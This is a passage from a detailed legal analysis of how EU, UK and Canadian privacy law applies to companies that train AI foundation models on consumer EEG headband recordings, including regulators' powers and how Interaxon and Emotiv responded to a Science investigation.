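The GDPR lets a company reuse personal data for a new purpose compatible with the original one. To judge compatibility, the company must consider the link between the purposes, the context in which it collected the data, the data's sensitivity, the consequences for the people concerned, and safeguards such as pseudonymisation. Colorado and California use similar factors, and training a general-purpose model would probably fail the EU test too.

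A company that originally relied on consent can't rely on the compatibility test, because it must get new consent for the new purpose. If explicit consent was the only lawful way to produce the sleep reports, the company must therefore also ask for consent to training. The EDPB's opinion does not cover compatibility or the rules on sensitive data, so a company could pass the legitimate interests test and still violate the GDPR.

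The GDPR treats scientific research more favourably, presuming it compatible with the original purpose if suitable safeguards are in place. The broad reading of research in its preamble includes privately funded work and technological development. A headband company could cite its conference talks and scientific papers to argue that its work qualifies.

Research on health data without consent also needs a basis in EU or national law, so whether it is allowed may vary between countries. German federal law, for example, allows such research if it is necessary and the researcher's interests substantially outweigh those of the people concerned. In 2020, the EDPS described genuine research as work that adds to society's collective knowledge and doesn't mainly serve private interests. A hospital that publishes a study of epilepsy fits this description better than a company that keeps its model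 secret and sells access to it. The research provisions are the company's best alternative to explicit consent, but it would have to prove that its project met the conditions in each country where it relied on them.

### The duty to inform

Before using personal data for a new purpose, a company must tell the person about that purpose. If the company collected the data directly from the person, the only exception is when the person already has the information, so research is not exempt. The duty applies whether or not the recordings are health data.

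The company in the example should therefore have told the customer before training started in spring 2025. Not doing so is probably its clearest breach of the GDPR. As under the US state laws, the amended policy of autumn 2026 doesn't fix this.

The EDPS considers transparency especially difficult with neurotechnology because people can't control what their brain signals reveal and may not understand the implications. A single sentence about "AI development" might therefore be too vague, even if the company had included it from the start. The company would also probably have needed a data protection impact assessment, similar to the one Colorado requires, before training a model on large numbers of sleep recordings.

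### Whether the trained model is anonymous

The GDPR could apply to the model as well as to the recordings. The EDPB rejected the idea that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous, since its weights may retain information that someone could extract. It treats a model as anonymous only if both of these risks are insignificant for every person in the training data:

- someone extracts personal data about them directly from the model;
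- someone obtains such data, deliberately or by accident, by querying the model.

A regulator applies the same "reasonably likely" standard to a model as to recordings, and may require more testing for a model that anyone can download than for one that only employees can use. The company should document how it prepared the data, what it did to prevent the model from memorising individual recordings, and how the model performed against known attacks, such as membership inference and reconstruction. Passing these tests shows only that the model resists the attacks tested.

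Brain foundation models might meet the standard, since nobody has extracted a customer's sleep recording from one. But there has been little testing, and the standard protects each person individually, including any customer who supplied an unusually large share of the recordings. A company can't rely on the lack of published attacks, because if it can't provide enough evidence, the regulator may conclude that it has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

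### What happens to an unlawfully trained model

The opinion covers three situations in which a company trained a model without a legal basis. The consequences depend on who uses the finished model and whether it contains personal data.

| Situation | The EDPB's approach | In the headband example |
|---|---|---|
| The model contains personal data and the same company uses it | Regulators decide case by case; the unlawful training may make later use unlawful too | Using the model in the sleep app could be a further breach |
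| The model contains personal data and another company uses it | The second company should check whether the developer trained it lawfully | A business partner would need to ask where the recordings came from |
| The model is anonymous | The GDPR doesn't apply to operating the model if this involves no personal data | The company might continue using the model, though regulators could still act on the original training |

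The last situation gives companies a strong reason to make their models anonymous, but the EDPB notes that a regulator can still impose corrective measures for the original training. The GDPR would also apply again whenever the company ran a customer's new recordings through the model.

A regulator's measures can include a fine, a temporary limit on processing and deletion of the unlawfully used recordings. If the company can't delete only part of the dataset, the regulator may order it to delete the whole dataset, the model or both. The regulator must consider whether this is proportionate, given the seriousness of the breach, the amount of data and whether retraining would solve the problem.

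If only some of the customers in the training data were in the EU, retraining the model without their recordings might be enough. Deleting the model would be easier to justify if the company couldn't separate those recordings or refused to retrain. The opinion describes EU regulators' powers over AI models more clearly than the Colorado and California laws describe those of state regulators, although it guides regulators and doesn't bind the courts. A customer can also demand erasure of unlawfully processed data, but this would cover the model only if it still contained their personal data.

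### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. They are not yet law. Three of the proposals bear on brain recordings:

- Information would not be personal data for a company that couldn't reasonably identify the person, even if another company could.
- A new Article 88c would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI.
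- A new exception would allow some processing of sensitive data in AI development.

Supporters presented the first change as a clarification in line with *EDPS v SRB*. The EDPS and the EDPB opposed it, and Wojciech Wiewiórowski, who heads the EDPS, said it would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data", as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, had removed the change from its draft by February 2026, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

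The governments changed course on AI training. In April they opposed Article 88c, a decision that Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* described as final, but by October they had accepted the idea again. Their position, agreed on 21 October and announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds wording on pseudonymisation. Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that it also includes a new Article 88bis on legitimate interests. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that people would keep their right to object, and that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position.

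The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and must then negotiate with the Council and the Commission. Its political groups still disagreed widely in October, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026). *Ranking* (2026), by the Austrian privacy group noyb, analysed more than 1,000 amendments to the GDPR and online privacy parts of the package.

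noyb called the Council's position "digital expropriation". A coalition of civil society groups, unions and businesses also urged lawmakers not to weaken fundamental rights, in LDH's *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026). Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* takes a milder view of the Commission's proposals, which it sees as adding legal certainty without fundamentally changing policy.

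Article 88bis's effect on headband companies would depend on whether sleep EEG is health data. If it isn't, the article would make legitimate interests a safer legal basis for training. Companies would still have to tell customers about the training, and customers couldn't make use of their right to object without knowing about it. If sleep EEG is health data, companies would also need an exception for sensitive data.

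The proposed exception for sensitive data probably wouldn't fill this gap. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), which supports the exception, describes it as covering sensitive data that appears "incidentally" in AI training. The Commission's version would require developers to try to avoid collecting such data and generally to remove any they find. A company training a brain foundation model collects EEG deliberately and can't remove it without losing the whole dataset. The Council's position also allows sensitive data in AI training with safeguards, and much depends on whether the final law limits the exception to incidental data.

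The Commission's definition of personal data would have mattered more to outsiders who receive recordings without names than to the company that collected them. The company would still have had the customer accounts, but a business partner without access to them could more easily have argued that the GDPR didn't apply to it.

### The AI Act and emotion recognition

The EU's AI Act regulates some uses of AI to infer emotions or intentions from biometric data. Its definition of biometric data, unlike the GDPR's, doesn't require that the data can identify someone, so it can cover EEG. Since February 2025, the Act has prohibited emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons, so an employer generally can't use an EEG headband to check whether staff are bored or frustrated.

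Emotion recognition elsewhere is classed as "high-risk" and is subject to requirements on testing, documentation and human oversight. A simplification law that took effect in July 2026 postponed these requirements from August 2026 to December 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) says the simplification law aims to help companies comply while keeping the Act's main provisions.

The Act's rules on emotion recognition would do little for the customer in the headband example. Sleep stages aren't emotions, and the preamble also excludes physical states such as fatigue. The rules would be more likely to cover a meditation headband that claims to detect anxiety or joy. Even then, they concern what the system infers about people, not whether its developer had permission to use their recordings.

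The Act also requires developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training data, which would have helped expose undisclosed training. But the Commission's guidelines focus on models that use very large amounts of computing power and generate text, speech, images or video. A brain foundation model probably falls outside them because its many tasks are all within a single field.

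### Medical device rules

As in the United States, whether the EU's medical device rules apply to a product depends mainly on what the manufacturer says it is for. A headband sold to diagnose insomnia or monitor epilepsy is a medical device, while one sold to help people relax or track their sleep usually isn't. Equipment that stimulates the brain with electrical currents or magnetic fields has to meet the rules even without a medical purpose, but this exception doesn't cover headbands that only record EEG.

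The Centre for Future Generations' *Brain-sensing wearables surge into regulatory grey zone, new analysis warns* points out that companies use phrases such as "Reduce stress in four minutes" while avoiding the clinical trials required for medical devices. If a regulator decided that a headband's advertising amounted to a medical claim, the manufacturer would have to prove that the device was safe and performed as intended. The GDPR would still govern consent to AI training.

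### The European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space, a regulation adopted in 2025, will make it easier to reuse health data for research, public policy and product development. It explicitly covers data from *wellness applications*, which include software and devices that give people health information outside medical care. A sleep headband and its app could qualify.

From March 2029, companies that hold such data will generally have to make it available for approved projects, which can include training AI. Very small companies are exempt unless national law provides otherwise. A public body will have to approve each application, and researchers will work with anonymised or pseudonymised data in a secure system. They won't be allowed to use it for advertising or to make decisions that harm the people concerned.

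People will be able to opt out of this reuse, but researchers won't need their consent. A customer who refuses to let a headband company train its own model could therefore still have to opt out separately from other organisations' projects. The regulation creates a supervised way to access health data, and doesn't retrospectively authorise training that a company carried out on its own. Its rules on reuse also take effect too late to cover the headband example.

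### Fines and companies outside the EU

The maximum GDPR fine for breaching the rules on consent, sensitive data or the duty to inform is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a headband company with a turnover of €30 million, the maximum would be €20 million, because 4% of its turnover is only €1.2 million. The actual fine must be proportionate and would probably be much lower. The maximum for breaching some other duties, such as the duty to carry out an impact assessment, is €10 million or 2% of turnover.

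Customers can also sue for compensation, including for distress. The Court of Justice has held that the harm need not reach a minimum level of seriousness, but customers must prove that the breach actually harmed them. This right to sue is broader than the one in Washington's law, which requires an injury to business or property. Awards for a single customer may still be small, so a collective case by a consumer organisation would put more pressure on the company.

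A company without an office in the EU must usually appoint a representative there if it processes health data on a large scale. It also can't use the arrangement that lets companies based in the EU deal mainly with one national regulator. A Canadian headband maker could therefore face separate investigations in France, Germany and Spain over the same AI model.

Collecting a fine from a company with no staff or property in the EU can be difficult. Regulators in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands have fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, more than €90 million in total, but they have struggled to enforce their decisions. An EEG headband company that depends on European customers has more reason to cooperate, because ignoring an order could put its sales there at risk.

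## The United Kingdom and Canada

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, and has since made it easier for companies to reuse personal data for scientific research. An EEG headband company could cite that change to defend training a foundation model on customers' recordings, but it would still need to have told them first. An older Canadian law requires consent for almost any new use of personal information. The law matters most for Interaxon, which is based in Toronto, but the federal privacy commissioner can't fine a company for ignoring it.

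### How the UK regulator classifies brain data

The UK GDPR defines health data and biometric data much as the EU version does, and it also applies to foreign companies that sell to people in the UK. However, UK courts don't have to follow judgments the EU's Court of Justice has given since the end of 2020, though they may take them into account. These judgments include the Meta and pharmacy rulings, which interpreted sensitive data broadly.

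The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law in the UK. In its report on neurotechnology, the ICO (2023) concluded that brain data about an identifiable person is always personal data. Whether it is also special category data, which gets extra protection, will often depend on why a company uses it and not on the device:

- Brain data that a company collects for medical purposes is likely to be health data.
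- Brain data that a company uses to identify someone is special category biometric data. The ICO expected this to be rare, because other biometric methods are cheaper and simpler.
- Brain data that a company uses to classify people, for example by mood or concentration, may not be special category data at all.

The ICO told companies not to assume that brain data is health data just because it comes from the body. But it was concerned that when brain data isn't health data, companies could classify people on a large scale without the extra safeguards health data requires, causing discrimination or distress. It also warned that data can change category, for instance if a record of an employee's concentration comes to reveal a mental health condition.

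The ICO's emphasis on purpose gives a headband company a better argument in the UK than in the EU, because the company can say it scores sleep for wellness and not for medicine. But that emphasis fits biometric data better than health data, because a year of sleep EEG could reveal a good deal about someone's health whatever the company's purpose.

The ICO also disagreed with the Neurorights Foundation, which wants explicit consent before any use of brain data. The ICO questioned whether people can give informed consent when they don't know what their brain signals will reveal, and said explicit consent isn't inherently better than other legal grounds. But it thought wellness companies might struggle to rely on legitimate interests, because the data is so intimate and customers have little idea what to expect. The company in the headband example never asked for consent to training, so legitimate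 interests is the main ground it has left.

### Guidance that has not arrived

In its 2023 report, the ICO promised specific guidance on brain data by 2025. It was still drafting that guidance in 2026, according to its list of guidance in development, and planned to open a public consultation in October and publish a final version in winter 2026/27. The consultation doesn't appear to have opened by early December.

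The ICO commissioned Nesta's *A citizens' jury exploring public views on neurotechnology and neurodata*, in which 20 members of the public met online three times in March 2026. Most were comfortable with devices that help people sleep, and jurors generally wanted users to control their own data through simple opt-in choices. They were surprised that brain data isn't automatically special category data, according to *Neurodata on the regulatory radar* (2026) by the law firm Lewis Silkin. The firm advises companies to treat it as special category data until the guidance appears. Twenty people can't represent public opinion, but the ICO says it will use the findings.

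The ICO has moved faster on general-purpose AI. In October 2026, it announced that it had secured data protection improvements from ten of the largest foundation model developers (DIGIT, *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers*, 2026). It also published expectations for generative AI developers. Jameson finds these broadly in line with the EU's guidance but notes differences over special category data (*Mind the gap*). The expectations would apply to a brain foundation model mainly by analogy.

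### Whether training a model is scientific research

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* changed several parts of the UK GDPR. Most of its remaining data protection provisions took effect on 5 February 2026, according to RPC's *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 commencement update* (2026). By then, the company in the headband example had been training models for most of a year.

The Act defines scientific research as "any research that can reasonably be described as scientific", whether public or private, commercial or non-commercial. Technological development counts so far as it meets the same test. Public health studies qualify only if they are also in the public interest. As the University of East Anglia (UEA) explains, scientific research was previously described only in a recital, an explanatory passage without legal force.

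A headband company could fairly argue that its first brain foundation model was research. Nobody knew how well self-supervised learning would work on recordings from four dry electrodes, and a team that tested this and published its results would be doing recognisable science. Retraining the model every few months to improve a product looks more like routine engineering, so the company would find it harder to defend the later versions as research, especially if it kept its methods and results secret.

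Calling the training research would help with the rule on secondary use. Like the EU version, the UK GDPR treats reuse for scientific research as compatible with the original purpose if the company follows certain safeguards. For example, it can't use identifiable data if the research would work without it. But the research label doesn't solve the company's other problems:

- If the company originally relied on consent as its legal basis for collecting the recordings, it can't use the research rule and must ask for consent again. It could avoid this restriction if it had relied on its contract with the customer to produce the sleep reports.
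- The Act states that compatible reuse isn't lawful merely because it is compatible. The company still needs a legal basis for the training, such as legitimate interests.
- If the recordings are health data, the company also needs explicit consent or another special exception. ICO's *What are the research provisions?* identifies the research exception, in the Data Protection Act 2018. That exception requires the research to be in the public interest, which the new definition of scientific research generally doesn't.

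The public interest requirement is a serious obstacle for a company that does not want to share its model. The dispute over whether sleep EEG is health data may therefore matter more than the question of whether training is research.

The company would also have to justify not telling its customers about the training. The 2025 Act added a research exception to the duty to tell people about a new use of data they had supplied themselves, which applies where telling them would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. The EU has no equivalent for data collected directly from the person. A headband company would struggle to use this exception because it can email its customers or put a message in the app. As in the EU, failing to disclose the training is probably the clearest breach.

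As an alternative for future projects, the Act now lets people give valid consent to an *area* of scientific research when researchers can't yet identify all the purposes. The request must follow recognised ethical standards and, where possible, let people agree to only part of the research. For example, a company could ask customers to support AI research on sleep disorders without listing every future model, but it couldn't treat acceptance of its general terms as consent to that research.

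### The minister's power to add categories

Under the 2025 Act, the Secretary of State can add new types of processing to the special category rules, subject to a vote in both Houses of Parliament. Ministers can also decide which exceptions apply to an added category. They can later use this power to remove what they have added, but not to remove the original categories.

A minister could therefore give all brain data extra protection without a new Act of Parliament, while the EU would have to amend the GDPR. Lewis Silkin says this may be an "agile solution" but that it remains to be seen whether it is the right one for brain data. The regulations would have to define brain data, and ministers could weaken the protection by adding a broad exception for AI development.

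### Wellness headsets and medical device rules

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) doesn't appear to have published a position specifically on EEG wellness headsets. As in the EU, whether a headset counts as a medical device depends mainly on what the manufacturer intends it to do.

The ICO expected consumer devices to blur the line between wellbeing and health, particularly when customers share recordings with doctors, and said this could change the data's category. The jurors wanted medical-grade testing for any device that makes explicit clinical claims.

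### Canada's consent rule

The Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA) has governed Canadian companies since 2001. It covers personal information that an organisation collects, uses or discloses in commercial activity, with no minimum revenue or number of customers. It lets any "individual" complain, not just Canadians, so a British or American customer could complain to Canada's privacy commissioner about a Toronto headband company.

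PIPEDA doesn't mention neural data. Under the Act, consent is valid only if the customer can reasonably be expected to understand the nature, purpose and consequences of what they are agreeing to. Under the commissioner's guidelines, companies must make the key points prominent, including any meaningful risk of significant harm. They generally need express consent if the information is sensitive or if customers wouldn't reasonably expect the use.

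Medical records are almost always sensitive under PIPEDA, but any information can be sensitive, depending on the context. The customer in the headband example therefore wouldn't have to prove that recordings of ordinary sleep count as health data. They could argue that a year of brain recordings from their bedroom is sensitive, and that they didn't expect the company to build a general-purpose model from it. Either argument would support requiring express consent.

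The rule on secondary use is also simpler than its equivalents in the US and Europe. Before a company uses information for a new purpose, it must identify that purpose and get consent, unless the law requires the use. It can't avoid this by arguing that training is "compatible" with producing sleep reports. The company in the example started training without identifying the new purpose or getting consent.

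PIPEDA has an exception for statistics and scholarly research, but it is much narrower than the UK's. The company must need the information for the research, keep it confidential and tell the commissioner before using it. Getting consent must also be impracticable, which would be hard to show for customers who use an app every night.

### Appropriate purposes

Even with consent, a company in Canada may use personal information only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate in the circumstances. Courts and the commissioner consider the sensitivity of the information, whether the company has a genuine business need, whether the practice meets that need, and whether a less intrusive method would achieve the same result at a comparable cost. They also consider whether the loss of privacy is proportionate to the benefits.

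A brain foundation model would probably pass this test if the company had trained it on recordings from willing customers. Better sleep analysis is a genuine business aim, and no other data could fully replace EEG. Training on every customer's recordings without telling them is harder to justify, because the company could have asked for volunteers. If the company used the model to help insurers reject people with signs of illness, that use might fail the test even if customers had consented.

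### The "serious possibility" test

PIPEDA covers only information about an identifiable person. The usual test comes from *Gordon v. Canada* (2008), in which the Federal Court held that information is personal if there is a "serious possibility" that someone could use it, alone or with other information, to identify a person. A later judgment defined a serious possibility as more than speculation but less than a probability. In *Gordon*, a journalist sought records of suspected drug side effects from a federal database, and the government withheld the field showing the province each report came from. The court agreed that this field could help identify patients when combined with other available information, such as obituaries.

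In the headband example, the nameless training copies are still personal information for the company, because it can match them to customers' accounts. This is less certain for a partner that receives only the copies. The EEG signal alone might not create a serious possibility of identifying one customer among many thousands, but a year of timestamps could.

### Why the commissioner mostly recommends

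Canada's privacy commissioner acts largely as an ombudsman and can't order a company to comply with PIPEDA, according to the law firm Blakes. The commissioner investigates, publishes findings and recommends changes, and can negotiate a binding compliance agreement if the company is willing.

If the company refuses to change, the commissioner or the customer who complained can go to the Federal Court. The court considers the evidence afresh and can order the company to correct its practices and pay damages, including for humiliation. A judge might treat continued use of an unlawfully trained model as a practice to correct, but PIPEDA doesn't mention deleting models. Fines of up to C$100,000 apply only to a few offences, such as obstructing an investigation or knowingly failing to report certain data breaches, and require a prosecution.

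### What provincial law adds

Quebec, Alberta and British Columbia have their own private-sector privacy laws, which *A Comparison of the PPCDA, PIPEDA, Quebec's Privacy Act and PIPA* (Gittens, Poirier and colleagues, 2026) compares with the federal rules. Ontario has no general equivalent, so PIPEDA remains the main law for a Toronto company, but the company may also have to follow provincial rules for customers in those three provinces.

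Regulators in all three provinces can issue binding orders. In 2021, they and the federal commissioner jointly found that the facial recognition company Clearview AI had collected Canadians' photos without consent and for an inappropriate purpose. After Clearview rejected their recommendations, the provincial regulators ordered it to comply, which the federal commissioner had no power to do.

Quebec has the heaviest penalties. Its regulator can impose penalties of up to C$10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and courts can impose larger fines for offences. The law requires express consent to use sensitive information for a new purpose. But it lets a company use personal information without consent when this is necessary for research and the information is de-identified, meaning it no longer *directly* identifies anyone. Removing names and email addresses might be enough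 to de-identify it. The company in the example could have a better defence in Quebec than under PIPEDA, provided the training was really research.

### Bill C-36

On 15 June 2026, Canada's federal government introduced Bill C-36, which would replace PIPEDA's privacy rules with a Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act. Two earlier bills, from 2020 and 2022, failed to become law. Fasken's *Bill C-36* (2026) describes the new bill as still based on consent.

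The bill would add substantial penalties, but reports differ on the maximums. *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns* (Rijo, 2026) gives C$10 million and 3% of global revenue, while *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (Parliament Audit, 2026) gives C$25 million or 5%. The 2022 bill set the lower of these maximums for administrative penalties and the higher for offences, which probably explains the difference.

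A new commission would enforce the law. The legal blog post *PIPEDA Replacement Tabled in House of Commons* (2026) objects that this "completely sidelines" the existing privacy commissioner. Supporters could answer that a regulator with stronger powers needs a different structure, but the change would take privacy cases away from the office with the most experience handling them.

Any exception for product research could matter more to headband customers than the size of the fines. The 2022 bill would have let companies use de-identified information for internal research and development without people's knowledge or consent. A similar rule in the final law could permit much of the training that PIPEDA currently forbids.

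The Parliament of Canada's record from summer 2026 shows the bill at second reading in the House of Commons, before any debate. Rijo reported in September that Parliament would decide in the autumn session whether to pass it. Even if the bill passes, it won't take effect until about 2030, according to an estimate by the law professor Michael Geist cited in Parliament Audit. PIPEDA would govern the training in the headband example whether or not the bill passes.

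### The 23andMe investigation

The British and Canadian regulators have already jointly investigated 23andMe, a genetic-testing company that held intimate data about customers in many countries. In 2023, attackers broke into 23andMe accounts by trying passwords stolen from other websites, then used a feature that connects genetic relatives to reach information about far more people. The breach affected almost 7 million customers, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation into a data breach at 23andMe* (2025).

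Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, said the two offices investigated the 23andMe breach together because of its international impact and the sensitivity of the data (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada*, 2025). Each office applied its own laws to the same security failures. In June 2025, they announced that 23andMe had failed to take basic steps to protect customers. The UK fined the company £2.31 million, but Canada had no power to impose a similar penalty, according to CP24 (2025).

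The same difference would affect a joint investigation of a headband company:

| Power | UK regulator | Canada's federal commissioner |
|---|---|---|
| Fine for unlawful training | Up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | None |
| Order a company to stop using data | Yes | No; must ask the Federal Court |
| Compensation for customers | Customers can sue directly | Customers can go to the Federal Court after the commissioner's report or the end of the investigation |

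Cooperation could still help both sides. Canada's commissioner can demand documents and testimony from a company in Toronto much more easily than a British regulator can, and the ICO can impose a fine based on the findings. The 23andMe investigation is a precedent for working together, but it concerned security and breach notification and didn't decide whether a company could reuse customers' data to build an AI model.

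23andMe filed for bankruptcy before the regulators finished their investigation, leaving it unclear what a buyer could do with the genetic data. The two offices wrote to the bankruptcy trustee to explain their legal requirements. Dufresne said the company's obligations "should continue to apply to any new owner", IAPP reported. That position would also matter to EEG headband customers, since many of the companies that *Science* reviewed allow brain data to pass to a buyer. Under PIPEDA, a buyer wanting to train its own model on old recordings would generally need consent for that new purpose, regardless of the sale agreement's terms.

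## What companies, regulators and lawmakers did in response

Interaxon and Emotiv changed their privacy policies because of the *Science* investigation. Interaxon now discloses that it trains AI on customers' recordings, and Emotiv reportedly asks for consent first. Press accounts mention no plan by either company to delete or retrain the models it had already built. General news coverage up to early December 2026 showed no official investigation, lawsuit or bill prompted by the article.

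### Interaxon's new wording

The investigation lasted a year. Press accounts don't give the date reporters first questioned Interaxon, but the company had changed its policy by 8 November, when a social media post reproduced by Tech Times UK mentioned the update.

Bradbury reports that the policy now says de-identified data *is* used to train machine-learning models, while Tech Times UK reports that it says the data *could be* used. Customers could not tell from the second version whether the company was training on their recordings at all. Nor could they tell from either version, as reported, whether a model will only improve their sleep reports or will also be offered to business partners.

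Neither account mentions a way for customers to agree or refuse, so the amendment does little to help Interaxon under laws that require opt-in consent, such as Connecticut's. It helps more in California, where disclosing a compatible purpose can make the use lawful, but only for recordings made after the disclosure.

The term "de-identified" also creates a risk for Interaxon, because a regulator can check whether it is accurate. If the company removes only names and email addresses and can still match recordings to accounts, the FTC could argue that the new policy is misleading in a way the old one wasn't.

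The amendment could even leave existing customers worse off if Interaxon applied it to old recordings. The company trained its model on 50,000 hours of recordings, a small fraction of what Muse claims to have collected. It has a strong commercial reason to want the rest. According to a social media post reproduced by 許, Interaxon told *Science* that brain data is "the most valuable part of the company". In the United States, the FTC's position on retroactive policy changes would be an obstacle to using the remaining recordings without asking customers.

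### What Emotiv's 2025 policy allowed

Opt-in consent would be a much bigger change for Emotiv, judging by its *Privacy Policy* (2025), which took effect on 3 July 2025. The policy classed EEG as non-personal because, on its own, it "does not and cannot identify you", a claim that the experiments on EEG identification contradict. Emotiv applied the same label to information it derived from the signals, including facial expressions and measures of mental performance.

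Most of the policy's protections covered only personal information, so this definition left the recordings with very few.

| Subject | Emotiv's terms in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| AI training | No mention. By accepting the licence agreement, customers let Emotiv use their EEG to provide and improve its services and for "scientific and historical research purposes" |
| Opting out | Available in some apps, but Emotiv restricted the service for customers who opted out |
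| Past recordings | If a customer withdrew consent, Emotiv could keep using their pseudonymised EEG. It would not undo earlier uses of personal information |
| Deletion | Closing an account destroyed the link between the customer and the recordings, but Emotiv kept the recordings |
| Sale of the company | A buyer could use personal information only as the policy allowed. The policy set no such limit for EEG |

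The research wording is almost identical to the wording Guido Girardi challenged in Chile. Nearly two years after the Chilean Supreme Court required specific consent for research, the company's general policy still relied on acceptance of a licence agreement. This didn't breach the court's order, which covered only Girardi's data, but it shows that the ruling changed little for other customers.

Emotiv already asked for specific consent when customers volunteered for experiments. It told them the purpose of the experiment and the intended use of their data, and they had to agree each time. It could have used the same process for AI training.

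The policy also weakens Le's suggestion that users had chosen to share their data. Under the July 2025 terms, customers shared their EEG by default when they used the headset, and they could lose features if they refused. Emotiv may have made a separate offer, but the policy doesn't describe one outside its experiments and games.

Emotiv said in *A Collaborative Approach to Neurotech Regulation* that it fully disclosed the categories of data it collected and its legal basis for collecting them. The 2025 policy listed EEG as a category, but its legal grounds applied only to personal information, so it gave none for the recordings. Disclosing what data a company collects also doesn't tell customers how the company will use it.

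Two other passages in Emotiv's policy would be awkward for the company in a dispute. Emotiv called itself a "HIPAA-covered entity" and said it collected protected health information when customers submitted EEG. HIPAA doesn't normally apply to a company that sells headsets directly to the public, so customers may have believed they had protections they lacked. The section on California rights covered only an older law about direct marketing, although California had treated neural data as sensitive since January 2025.

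### Emotiv's move to opt-in

Emotiv was already describing brain data differently before the *Science* article appeared. Its *Cookie Policy* (2026), effective 6 August, refers to "Neural Data" and "Consumer Health Data" and places both under the main privacy policy and a separate consumer health data policy, which Washington's health data law requires. The company also promised never to use cookies or advertising technology to target ads based on EEG, but that promise doesn't cover AI training. Nothing in the document connects it to the questions from *Science*, so Emotiv may simply have been updating its policies to comply with state law.

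The change on training became public later. 許 reported on 13 November, in an article first published by the Taiwanese site TechNews, that Emotiv would use de-identified neural data to train models only if users had explicitly opted in. 許 attributes the change to pressure from the investigation but doesn't say when Emotiv made it or quote the new wording.

If the report is accurate, Emotiv's change goes further than Interaxon's. Opt-in consent could satisfy the Colorado and Connecticut rules on sensitive data and the EU's requirement of explicit consent, as long as the request is specific and separate from the general terms. But consent might not count as freely given if Emotiv still restricted the service for people who refused.

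### Customers whose recordings trained a model

Neither change removes anyone's recordings from a trained model. Tech Times UK points out that Interaxon had used its customers' recordings before it updated its policy. At best, the amendment gives those customers a late explanation, and only if they read the new policy.

Emotiv's opt-in rule could do more for existing customers, depending on how the company applies it to recordings it already holds. Emotiv could ask these customers for consent to use their old recordings, then train the next version of its model from scratch on those whose owners agree. If it asks only about future recordings, the old ones may stay in the training set. 許 doesn't say which approach Emotiv chose.

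People who closed their Emotiv accounts under the 2025 terms may be in the worst position. Emotiv kept their recordings but destroyed the link to their names, so it might answer a deletion request by saying it can no longer tell which files are theirs. An EU regulator might question whether such recordings are anonymous, since timestamps or the signal itself could still identify someone. But a former customer would find it hard to prove which recordings were theirs. A customer who wants their recordings deleted would therefore do better to ask explicitly before closing the account.

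Bradbury advises headband users to ask companies about opting out and deleting their data. That could keep a recording out of future training, but it won't remove the recording's influence from a model already trained on it. Neurosity, which also makes EEG headsets, asked in an article written before the investigation became public whether a person's data is "truly deleted" if a model trained on it remains. As a competitor, Neurosity has an interest in making customers worry about other companies' data practices, but its technical point is correct.

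### What other headset makers had promised

Before the article appeared, several companies had already made stronger promises than Interaxon or Emotiv, which shows that asking users first was a realistic option for a consumer business.

NextSense sells earbuds that record EEG and play sounds intended to deepen sleep. Davis Wright Tremaine describes them as the first wireless earbuds with built-in EEG sensors. In *How we keep your data safe*, Shure (2025) promised that the company would "never sell, share, or use your data without your explicit consent". Data sharing is off by default, and customers can delete their data at any time. The promise doesn't mention AI, but "use" is broad enough to include training.

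Neurable, another headset maker, says its consent is opt-in and time-limited. It promises not to "strip functionality without consent", which seems to mean that customers who refuse will keep their features. The company says it trains models on brain data, which it describes as "ethically-sourced, consented, de-identified". It says it uses the data only to improve what its products can do for users and doesn't sell brain data.

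These descriptions come from the companies themselves, partly as marketing, and don't prove how either company handles its recordings. But a regulator could hold the companies to them. If NextSense trained a model on recordings without asking, the FTC could point to a specific broken promise, which would be hard to do if the company's policy had never mentioned AI.

The general coverage of the *Science* article included no statement from a trade association. Industry groups were active when states wrote their neural data laws, so they may well comment if lawmakers propose new ones.

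### Official responses up to early December 2026

There are no reports of official action, but someone may still have acted. A legislator's letter, a notice on a regulator's website or a claim in a local court could easily have escaped wider attention. Regulators often make enquiries privately before they announce an investigation.

A month is a short time for regulators to respond. The British and Canadian regulators, for example, announced their joint investigation of 23andMe in June 2024, about eight months after the company disclosed its data breach. State lawmakers have also had little opportunity to act, since California's new legislature doesn't convene until 7 December 2026 and Colorado's until January.

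Some coverage could give the impression that lawmakers were already reacting. Leong (2026), writing for the technology site HotHardware on 9 November, described a "patchwork of regional pressure" and mentioned lawmakers in California and Colorado who had started to update their privacy statutes. Those updates date from 2024. Other initiatives came closer to the article's publication but still preceded it:

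- Cooley (2026) surveyed that year's state bills on neural data in February.
- Johnson (2026), in *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?*, described companies, unions and lawmakers competing in August to shape California's rules on such data. Governor Newsom signed the law on brain monitoring at work on 30 September.
- The body that gives the European Commission independent ethics advice published Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI* in September.

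The Interaxon case could still influence how officials use these laws and proposals. It is a documented example of a company training AI on brain recordings without telling customers, whereas earlier debates relied mostly on surveys of privacy policies and predictions about future misuse.

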